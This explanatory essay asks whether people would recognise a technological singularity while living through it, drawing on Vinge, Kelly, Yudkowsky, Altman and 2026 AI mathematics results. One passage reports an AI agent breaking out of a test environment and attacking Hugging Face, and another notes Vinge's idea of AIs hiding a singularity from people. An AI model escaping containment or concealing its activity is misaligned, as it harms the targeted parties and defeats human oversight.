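# Would people notice a technological singularity while living through it?

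## What it would mean to recognise a singularity

A technological singularity is a proposed period in which technology, usually through smarter-than-human intelligence, changes human affairs so much that earlier experience stops being a guide. People have long disputed whether one will come. A separate question is whether the people living through one would recognise it from within, which means correctly judging that the transformation is under way while it is still happening.

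In his June 2025 blog essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He granted that robots were not yet walking the streets and that most people did not talk to AI all day. Either an enormous change had begun while most people's days went on as before, or the head of an AI company had mistaken a few very good years in his own industry for something much bigger. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reported heated arguments over the claim on social media. Part of the difficulty is that "singularity" has several meanings, and what there would be to notice depends on which one is meant.

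### One word, several meanings

The usage goes back at least to Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann. They discussed the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These, he wrote, gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The remark is one sentence long and does not mention thinking machines. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who made the term popular, took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) instead treated superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity.

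Ulam's sentence records an attempt by two people to recognise a singularity from within, by describing how their own time looked to them. Its wording is guarded ("appearance", "approaching"). In the same memoir, Ulam says that von Neumann correctly guessed most of the political events leading to the Second World War, and that after the war he thought another calamity extremely likely almost at once. He was wrong about the calamity, which shows that people can raise false alarms about their own time as well as miss what is happening in it.

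By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, sorted its users into three schools. His *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) gives each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change argues that people expect about as much change ahead as they have seen in their own lifetimes, and that this is too little because new technology speeds up the development of more technology. In the strong version, the acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky names the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

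The event-horizon school, which he credits to Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours would create a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong version, called the event-horizon claim, is that people living before that future cannot predict it at all.

The intelligence-explosion school goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction past the critical point. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons until it reaches physical limits.

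Yudkowsky's point was that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, to describe the computers of 2099, and suppose smarter-than-human AI arrives on the way. The forecaster is now claiming to outguess minds that, on the event-horizon claim, nobody can outguess. He is also assuming that research keeps its old pace after those minds take it over, which the strong explosion claim denies. The explosion and the horizon clash as well, since anyone who says that the loop will run straight up to the physical limits has made a prediction about the far side. (Yudkowsky also says that Vinge coined the word. Ulam's memoir is 35 years older than Vinge's essay.)

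Someone can hold all three core claims and still not know what to look for. The mathematics of growth helps a little. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews models in which the stock of knowledge X grows as dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up new discovery. With φ = 1, growth is exponential. X doubles every (ln 2)/g years for as long as the law holds, so a person at any date sees the same proportional rise ahead, and no date is special. With φ above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if φ = 2 and the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five and the one after that two and a half, so X reaches infinity after twenty years.

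Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that only hyperbolic growth contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, and that in finite natural systems frictions typically bend the curve into an S long before it reaches infinity. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds the condition for hyperbolic growth harder to meet than recent economic models suggest, because the time each feedback cycle takes has to fall rapidly towards zero. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge explained the name "singularity" as a place where some regularity breaks down, with nothing necessarily becoming infinite. An observer inside the process could detect hyperbolic growth from doubling times that keep getting shorter, though the curve would never reach its asymptote. Exponential growth lacks this signal, so the observer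 would see only the changes themselves and have no obvious moment to raise the alarm.

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "singularity", and one of them nearly settles the question by definition. Some writers use the word for the inflexion point, where technological growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. People alive at that moment could hardly identify it with confidence, because they would need to see the rest of the curve to know that the slowdown was not just a pause.

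### Terms for the AI milestones

Most of the current argument runs on four other terms, and they do not all measure the same thing.

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition imagined something far too small. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

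AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The term describes what a system can do, regardless of what happens to society, and there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's definition, quoted by TIME, requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several competing definitions. One requires only that a system carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. Another requires it to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A third uses test batteries from human psychology to score ten separate abilities. A system might meet the easiest of these definitions years before the hardest, so two careful people with the same facts can disagree about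 whether AGI has arrived without either having missed anything.

Superintelligence is an intelligence far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues set the bar higher than any individual, at the level of large organisations of humans. Altman has proposed a test, reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. A system would pass if it would do better as US president, head of a major company or head of a large laboratory than any person could, even a person helped by AI.

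Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. Sandberg distinguishes the speed of a takeoff, which might be on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history, from its extent, which might be one small group or the whole economy. A fast takeoff in one company could be obvious only to its staff, while a slow one across the economy would affect everyone but could be mistaken for ordinary progress.

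There are now rough estimates of how quickly a fast singularity could unfold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an explosion as AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. Whether this happens depends mainly on r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the AI research. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress fades. The paper cites estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, after which a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates rest on limited data and stylised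 models. If they are anywhere near right, AI research could go from visibly speeding up to being transformed in less time than it takes to finalise many official statistics.

### Who or what would do the noticing

Whether people would notice a singularity depends on which people and by what means. There are at least four possible means: daily experience, the judgment of insiders, statistics, and the judgment of later historians.

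Most people imagine recognising a singularity through daily experience, which depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into general use. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) argues that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and workers have to decide when to trust the systems. Daily experience can also make steady progress look sudden. Sandberg describes a model of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence climbs at a constant rate from a very low start. People barely register differences below the human level, so they notice nothing for a long time and then see a startling jump as the machines pass through the narrow human range.

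People inside AI companies see new systems first, and some say the singularity has already begun. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote much the same, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their remarks came after an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this fell short of a singularity because the AI had not set its own goals or sustained itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down.

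Insiders also disagree. Two months later Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, wrote that productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they were probably approaching it. Altman and Pachocki both work at OpenAI, so access to information probably does not explain much of the difference. More likely, they are using different definitions. A singularity defined as accelerating change can be under way in 2026 even if one defined as a self-sustaining explosion is not.

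The right statistics, if they existed, would depend less on anyone's impressions or commercial interests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds no commonly agreed measure of the automation of AI research and no clear understanding of which data would measure the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own count of how much of its research and development AI systems carry out by themselves, with people supervising only from a distance. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% that August, but nobody has established what percentage would mean that an intelligence explosion had started. Chan and colleagues also warn that much of the relevant data is held inside the companies, where substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. They want governments to consider compulsory reporting, partly to detect the start of an explosion.

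Later historians know how things turned out, so their judgement, however good, cannot count as recognising a singularity while living through it. Muehlhauser's chart also depends on hindsight. The industrial revolution stands out on it because the chart includes the two centuries that followed.

### Begun and complete

Altman claimed that takeoff had *started*. Recognising the start of a transformation requires different evidence from recognising one that is complete. People can compare the world before and after a completed change, but at the start they can only observe the process and judge where it leads.

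Muehlhauser makes this distinction in a footnote about forecasts. Open Philanthropy had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and he explains that this required only that an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution be more or less "locked in" by then, even if people had not yet felt it. A locked-in change may be almost invisible at the time. Someone who announces it is partly making a forecast, and could have every current fact right and still be wrong, for instance if r drops below 1 a year later.

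Genewein and colleagues think that a series of transformative changes across many fields may be a more accurate picture than a single step in which AGI arrives and society changes. People living through such a series might recognise each change without ever being able to say that the singularity was complete.

### Unpredictable and unnoticed

The event-horizon claim invites a slide from "nobody could have predicted it" to "nobody would notice it". Those are separate claims. Vinge, with whom people most associate unpredictability, said in an interview that the event would be spectacular enough to leave no question, as The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be 'very obvious'* (2011) relates. The writer of that piece then toyed with the opposite idea, a secret fast takeoff that had already happened underground and was slowly leaking out. Each combination of the two claims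 is at least coherent:

| | Noticed at the time | Unnoticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted beforehand** | Kurzweil's forecast in 2005 of a merger of humans and computers around 2045, through an unmistakable break (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | AGI as Altman describes it: he forecast in 2024 that it would pass with little effect on society, and later suggested that it had "whooshed by" (Windows Central) |
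| **Unpredictable beforehand** | Vinge's singularity: beyond prediction, but too spectacular to miss (The Kurzweil Library) | A secret takeoff whose results nobody outside could foresee, and which nobody outside detects (The Kurzweil Library) |

These examples are claims and thought experiments, not established events. Kurzweil's example needs qualifying because, although he forecast a date and an outcome, Quiroz-Gutierrez describes his singularity as also making further technological progress impossible to predict. A person can foresee an event without knowing much about what will follow. Predicting an event and noticing it are logically independent, but they may still be related in practice. Surprise might make an event easier to notice, while not knowing what to expect might make its early signs easier to overlook.

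Vinge and Kurzweil think a singularity would be unmistakable. Altman thinks living through one would feel manageable, as each wonder became routine. Others say it has already happened. Another view is that only later generations can judge an event's significance, because it depends on what the event leads to. The event-horizon claim is only about prediction, so a person could hold it alongside any of these views.

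## The view that it would be unmistakable

Vernor Vinge argued at greatest length that nobody could miss a singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he explained why he expected it to be sudden. Animals, he wrote, adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" trials in their heads. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as humans had left other animals. They could also design still better machines in less time.

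For this reason Vinge expected the change to come "faster than any technical revolution seen so far". He thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, whom he imagined protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters. He predicted that the human era would already be over "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

Vinge did expect some symptoms before the singularity. Automation would move into higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace more quickly. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. These symptoms are weak evidence, because a long run of ordinary technical progress would produce them too. Vinge described one such run, in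 which nobody could automate the design of ever more complex hardware. Computers would become very powerful and then stop improving, and no machine would ever "wake up". People would probably see that period as a golden age, and in its early years they could easily mistake it for the approach to a singularity.

### How one would know

In 2011 the science fiction site io9 asked Vinge how people could tell that a singularity had happened. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens* recounts the interview, which the interviewer filmed at Comic-Con, and The Kurzweil Library transcribed his answers. Vinge said one sign would be events in the real world that no human can explain. The other would be meeting people who say the singularity has happened and who "can demonstrably outperform you in everything you do". He joked that if there has been no singularity by 2070, believers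 will still tell you that it happened and you never noticed.

He made the same point seriously in another interview. In *time will tell*, Marshall suggested to him that people might no more notice a singularity than ants notice people, and that for all anyone knew it had happened last Tuesday. Vinge replied that it would be "strikingly evident" even if the comparison with ants was a good one. He thought a long-term rise in claims of an "Invisible Singularity" would probably be a defensive measure by enthusiasts whose singularity had failed to arrive. Disappointed forecasters would make such claims whether or not they were true, which is a good reason to give the claims little weight but does not show that they are false.

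Vinge also conceded to Marshall that a singularity that came from AI alone might be harder to perceive, especially if the AIs wanted to hide it from people. He saw no strong reason why they would, and he expected spectacular physical effects and breakthroughs that no ordinary human understood. His confidence therefore rests partly on a guess about what superhuman minds would want, which fits awkwardly with his view that their future was beyond prediction.

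### What the word requires

The critic Alan Jacobs argued in The New Atlantis that if a singularity could happen without our noticing, or if people could debate whether it had happened, it could not be the one its "worshippers" hope for. "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all," he wrote, using the theological word for the final event of history. He was replying to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who had argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and ended long ago.

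Jacobs's argument is fair against people who are waiting for a kind of salvation. If they can't tell whether it has come, they haven't got what they hoped for. But the argument is about what deserves to be called a singularity. Suppose that AI far beyond human ability appeared in 2030 and remade the economy over the next thirty years, while most people thought only that their gadgets were getting better. By Jacobs's rule this would not be a singularity, but people would still have failed to notice the largest change in their history.

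Vinge's definition of the singularity never required that people notice it. In a later interview that Socrates (2012) reported, he still defined it by superhuman intelligence alone. He could therefore concede, without contradicting his definition, that a singularity made of pure AI might be hard to perceive. His claim that the singularity would be unmistakable was a prediction that could be wrong.

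### How much depends on speed

On this view, people could not miss a change this large happening this fast. Vinge left the speed open. In his 2005 talk, he described a hard takeoff that might last less than 100 hours and begin without obvious precursors, more like a natural disaster than a social change. He also described a soft takeoff lasting years, whose exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate".

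The argument is strong for a hard takeoff. People would have no time to get used to one set of conditions before the next arrived, and anyone could compare the world with how they remembered it a week earlier. Even then, they would not notice until the effects reached them from wherever the takeoff began.

The argument's main premise does not hold in a soft takeoff. Vinge's two signs could still appear, since neither requires rapid change, but they might appear in one field at a time, with people disputing each case. People would then probably recognize the singularity late, some long before others. In the early years they would still be debating whether a singularity was happening, so by Jacobs's rule they would not be in one.

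Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, the case in which his claim that the singularity would be obvious is weakest, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. He told Marshall that the internet and its users might together become superhuman through a soft takeoff, while other routes could lead to either kind of takeoff, perhaps depending on whether there was a military arms race. The year and a half that Chan and colleagues estimate for a tenfold speed-up falls between his two cases. It is about 130 times as long as Vinge's 100 hours, but still very short by the standards of economic history.

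### Unexplained results in 2026

The closest thing so far to Vinge's first sign comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Specialists can take months or years to review a single major result.

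About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts, but it withdrew three the next day, when a sign error came to light, and revised fourteen others. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

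Outsiders have since confirmed part of this. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all of OpenAI's Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". This check shows that the code proves the formal statement it contains, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the real problem. The accompanying paper may also differ from the code. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found such a mismatch in an earlier OpenAI result, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but that it differs from the paper.

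One claim from the October batch now has much firmer support. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The pattern of these zeros governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero is a complex number whose real part is exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model claimed a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and gave a 49-page proof. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

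Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how experts had already vetted the formal statement, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right theorem, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. If all the zeros in question lie at 1/2, none can lie above 7/8, so Alpöge's proof also confirms the result that OpenAI's model had claimed in October, though it does not show whether the model's own 49-page argument was sound.

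Vinge had used this theorem as an example, telling Marshall that if people enhanced their own minds, they might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann conjecture that seemed as obvious as balancing a cheque book. When the proof arrived in 2026, it did not seem obvious. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports Alpöge's warning that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

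This meets the first sign only loosely. Vinge meant real-world events that no human could explain. Mathematicians know where the Riemann proof came from, and each of its steps follows logical rules that people wrote. They did not at first understand why the proof works, but they began to almost at once. By 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had cut it to about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes how Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo laid out the core argument in 15 steps.

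On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) presents it as the missing human explanation, which may be premature. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the same day as Holtz's note, cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understood the proof. MeteoWeb also reports as fact that the proof has a 250,000-page written version, which Alpöge had already called a joke.

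In another case, people are further behind. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well founded. OpenAI convened five outside physicists, who accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean version matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI had not released that text, so other mathematicians could not try to understand it. If such results kept accumulating and experts stopped coming to understand them, mathematics would be much closer to what Vinge described.

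### Why the second sign is not met

Some people, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, say the singularity has begun. But the sign is only complete if the people saying so can also outperform everyone they meet at everything, and neither man can.

Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, wrote of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". He may have been picturing people with enhanced minds, but that standard is no easier for AI systems to meet. The mathematician Kit Yates argues that people will remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares it to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo). Even if he is right, mathematics is only one endeavour, and an unusual one, because software such as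 Lean can check the answers. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable, according to Hindustan Times.

People also did part of the work in mathematics. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. People did more of the work elsewhere, and even at Anthropic they were still leading most of the research and development in August 2026, by the company's own count.

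We can't tell from this how long the second sign will stay unmet, and recent guesses about the limits of AI have held up poorly. In October 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said on a podcast that AI still could not touch the Riemann hypothesis, and he predicted that humans and AIs together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge's announcement came five weeks later, Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. Vinge had expected the decisive event to surprise even the experts, and this one did, although they noticed it immediately. They could check within a day that the proof was correct, but no comparable check exists for whether it was part of a singularity.

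## The view that it would feel ordinary

Vinge's case depended on speed, since a change that arrived within days would leave nobody time to get used to it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay written in early 2006 for The Technium, his online book in progress. He accepted that something very large was under way but expected life to keep looking ordinary for the next hundred years while it happened. He reissued the essay in his newsletter around the start of 2026.

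Kelly's essay mixes two arguments, either of which could be right even if the other were wrong. The first is about the shape of a growth curve, and the second is about whether anyone can perceive a new level of organisation from the level below it.

### The cliff at the edge of the chart

The curve argument starts from exponential growth. On ordinary graph paper, an exponential curve looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply at the right-hand edge. The steep part appears wherever the chart ends, though most people would see it as a turning point.

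Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years. On a chart that ends today, half of the line's height comes from the last ten years and three-quarters from the last twenty. Someone who redraws the chart ten years from now will see the same shape, with today's peak only halfway up. Kelly's essay includes drawings by Philip Winston that extend a curve by ten years at a time, so that each part that once looked steep comes to look flat. Kelly concluded that the singularity is "a traveling mirage" that has always been near and always will be.

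Kelly also used a chart from Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. It plots major events in the history of life and technology, with the time since each event along the bottom and the time until the next one up the side. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal steps represent equal multiples. The events fall close to a straight line, and Kurzweil's version stopped about thirty years short of the present. The political writer Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, and it seemed to show the singularity happening right now. Kelly thought that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was due that year.

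That May, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. On a logarithmic axis that counts back from the present, equal steps to the right lead from a thousand years ago to a hundred, then ten, then one, then a tenth. The axis never reaches the present, so nobody can use it to forecast. Kurzweil would extend a trend only on a chart with a linear time axis, and only after checking that the technologies behind the trend still had room to grow. He claimed only that the chart of events showed that the pace had picked up. Kelly had used the extension to show that such a chart could not date a singularity, and Kurzweil agreed with him on that narrow point.

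Kurzweil also granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. (Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes an unmistakable break to him, which is stronger than what he wrote here.) But he objected that the same smooth growth can have very different effects at different sizes. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected machines to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million machines to 20, 40 and 80 million, and the consequences were far greater.

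Between those two episodes the network grew a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings in ten years, so its growth had not sped up. But it had become large compared with the number of people in the world. Kelly was right that no date is special on an exponential curve, but the year when a network reaches the general public still matters a great deal to the people living through it. Kurzweil described when the internet became transformative, but he did not ask when its users realised that it had.

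### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The curve argument also covers fewer cases than Kelly supposed, because it holds only if the doubling time stays constant. In a Hacker News discussion of *The Singularity Is Always Near* in February 2026, the commenter DavidSJ objected that in mathematical models of a singularity, the growth rate itself rises. The commenter accepted that physical limits rule out a true infinity, but thought growth could pass through many orders of magnitude before reaching them.

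Two quantities that both start at 1 and double in the first ten years illustrate the difference. The steady one keeps doubling every ten years, so after *t* years it equals 2^(t/10). The accelerating one is the earlier example of hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings fit into twenty years (10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20). The curve 20/(20 − *t*) passes through all these doublings and grows without limit as *t* approaches 20.

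| Years from the start | Steady quantity | Accelerating quantity | Years left until year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 5 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 1.25 |
| 19.375 | 3.8 | 32 | 0.625 |

At year 10 the two quantities are equal. An observer who had seen only one doubling could not tell which was which at that point, but it would be obvious by year 17.5.

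In the steady case, anyone who mistakes the steep edge of the chart for a singularity will date it to their own time, whether that is year 0 or year 10. In the accelerating case, people at different times can calculate the same date. The time remaining always equals the length of the last doubling, so calculations made at year 10 and year 15 both give year 20. As long as the pattern holds, this singularity is not an illusion created by the observer's position in time.

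A defender of Kelly could reply that the accelerating curve also looks the same at every stage to an observer who speeds up with it. If each lifetime lasted one doubling, each would look much like the last. But people do not speed up. In this example the tenth doubling takes about a week and the thirteenth less than a day, while a night's sleep, a school year and a human lifetime stay the same length. Another Hacker News commenter similarly argued that progress on the scale of the industrial revolution within one lifetime would be a big deal whatever the curve looked like. A third suggested placing the singularity at the point where progress becomes too fast for people to process collectively. That rate is finite, so a curve could reach it without going anywhere near infinity.

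Nobody knows yet whether each doubling in AI research will take less time than the last. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of returns to research effort that imply it would, but those estimates rest on limited data.

### The view from one level down

Kelly considered the levels argument the more important of the two. In the Technium essay he wrote that the transitions people call singularities are "completely imperceptible" from within, because a shift to a new level of organisation is visible only from the new level. A mind is unimaginable at the level of a single neuron. As a few neurons multiply and form an alert mind, the neuron's surroundings change only through the slow arrival of more neurons, with no moment of disruption. Kelly thought people had acquired language and writing in the same way.

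Kelly illustrated this with a friend's story. Cavemen are sitting round a fire 100,000 years ago when one excitedly tells the others that they are talking. Another asks whether he has finished with his bone and whether he has been drinking again. When Kelly told the technology investor Esther Dyson his theory, she compared the experience to waking up, because a dreamer does not know that waking is possible. Kelly expected things to speed up during the coming transition, but thought this would only hide the real change, which was in the underlying rules. People would slowly notice that they had new tools, and then that they had had them for a while.

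The arithmetic above does not affect the levels argument, which does not depend on any growth curve. But the neuron is a poor comparison. A neuron can't notice anything, so its failure to notice the mind tells us little about people, who count things, keep records and argue about where they are heading. People often study larger systems that they belong to, such as economies, languages and epidemics, sometimes while those systems are changing.

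The campfire story doesn't support Kelly's conclusion either, because one of the men notices the change and says so at the time, though he can't convince anyone. The story is a joke and not evidence of how language began. Taken as a guide, it suggests that a few people would recognise the change from within and the rest would not believe them. Kelly was in a similar position. He wrote that the coming shift was real, although by his own account nobody could yet perceive it. He must have inferred it from things he could see, and other people could do the same.

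In 2026 a reader of the newsletter version raised a different objection, that the singularity was never really about the rate of change. In a phase transition, such as water freezing, the temperature changes smoothly while the arrangement of the molecules changes abruptly. New ways of coordinating people might appear just as abruptly on top of smooth technical progress. A reply, apparently by Kelly, admitted to having conflated two ideas and agreed that "we could have a phase transition any day now". This is a large concession, because if the rules can change suddenly while technical progress stays smooth, then smooth progress is no reason to expect that the change will feel smooth.

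Kelly still thinks in terms of levels. According to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994*, he regards neural networks as the prime example of systems whose abilities emerge from the bottom up, and he says deep learning worked much better than anyone predicted. In October 2026 he described on The Technium a possible world fifty years ahead in which "most AI is invisible". This forecast is about where the machines will be, and everyone could still know about them, just as most people know they have electricity without ever seeing the wiring in their walls.

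The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared living through a singularity to falling into a black hole. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as saying that, to a person crossing the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, "everything still seems the same as before". The comparison suits a point of no return, which people might well pass without knowing it. It gives less support to the idea that the whole transformation would go unnoticed, because someone who kept falling would eventually feel gravity pulling their body apart.

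In *Peri-Singular*, the writer Mark Pesce recalls telling Vinge over dinner that a singularity would have a fairly long run-up, and Vinge roaring back that he was a "GRADUALIST!" Pesce argues that a singularity might look sudden only from a distance in time, like the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, which looks instantaneous in the rocks but took tens of thousands of years or more. The extinction, however, lasted at least hundreds of human generations, so no animal alive at its start could have compared it with the end. A ten-year takeoff would fit easily within one person's memory, so the people in it could make that comparison. Pesce still calls himself a gradualist, but he does not find 2026 ordinary and writes that each day feels more overwhelming.

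### Wonders that become routine

Sam Altman's version is more modest than Kelly's. He announced in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started, and so claimed to have recognised it from within, but he expected living through it to seem ordinary. Fortune (2025) took the title as a sign that he sided with those who expect a slow takeoff, or at least a slowish one.

Altman argues that the change would feel ordinary because people's expectations keep rising. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. They marvel that it can make a diagnosis or write a small computer program, then wonder when it will find cures or create an entire company. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes", he writes, meaning that people come to expect them as a minimum. He is describing habituation, the fading of a response to something repeated,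 which psychologists can study by experiment. He predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, even though the decade will probably be wildly different from any before it. He expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable".

He also gives a mathematical reason, which is that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve. This is the same argument as Kelly's. If a quantity doubles every ten years and is 100 today, it was 12.5 thirty years ago and will be 800 thirty years from now. The gain over the next thirty years is eight times the gain over the last thirty, and this ratio is the same from any date. People who have coped with the growth so far can therefore take some comfort, since the growth ahead of them looked just as steep in the past.

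Elsewhere in the essay, however, Altman imagines AI that does a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, which would make research ten or 120 times faster. This implies that doubling times will shorten, so the earlier reassurance does not apply. He asks readers to recall how wild a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what those five years were like. They were manageable for most people, but if the next five years hold a century of research, we can infer very little from the last five about how they will feel.

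When the essay came out, critics also objected that Altman had drawn a conclusion about superintelligence from a time before anyone had built it. They argued that the world would become strange once superintelligence existed, not while people were merely close to building it. They also doubted that people had adapted to AI at all, because most were busy and had picked out a few easy uses without finding out what else it could do. Finally, they pointed out that people had families and swam in lakes three thousand years ago, so a future with both could still differ enormously from the present.

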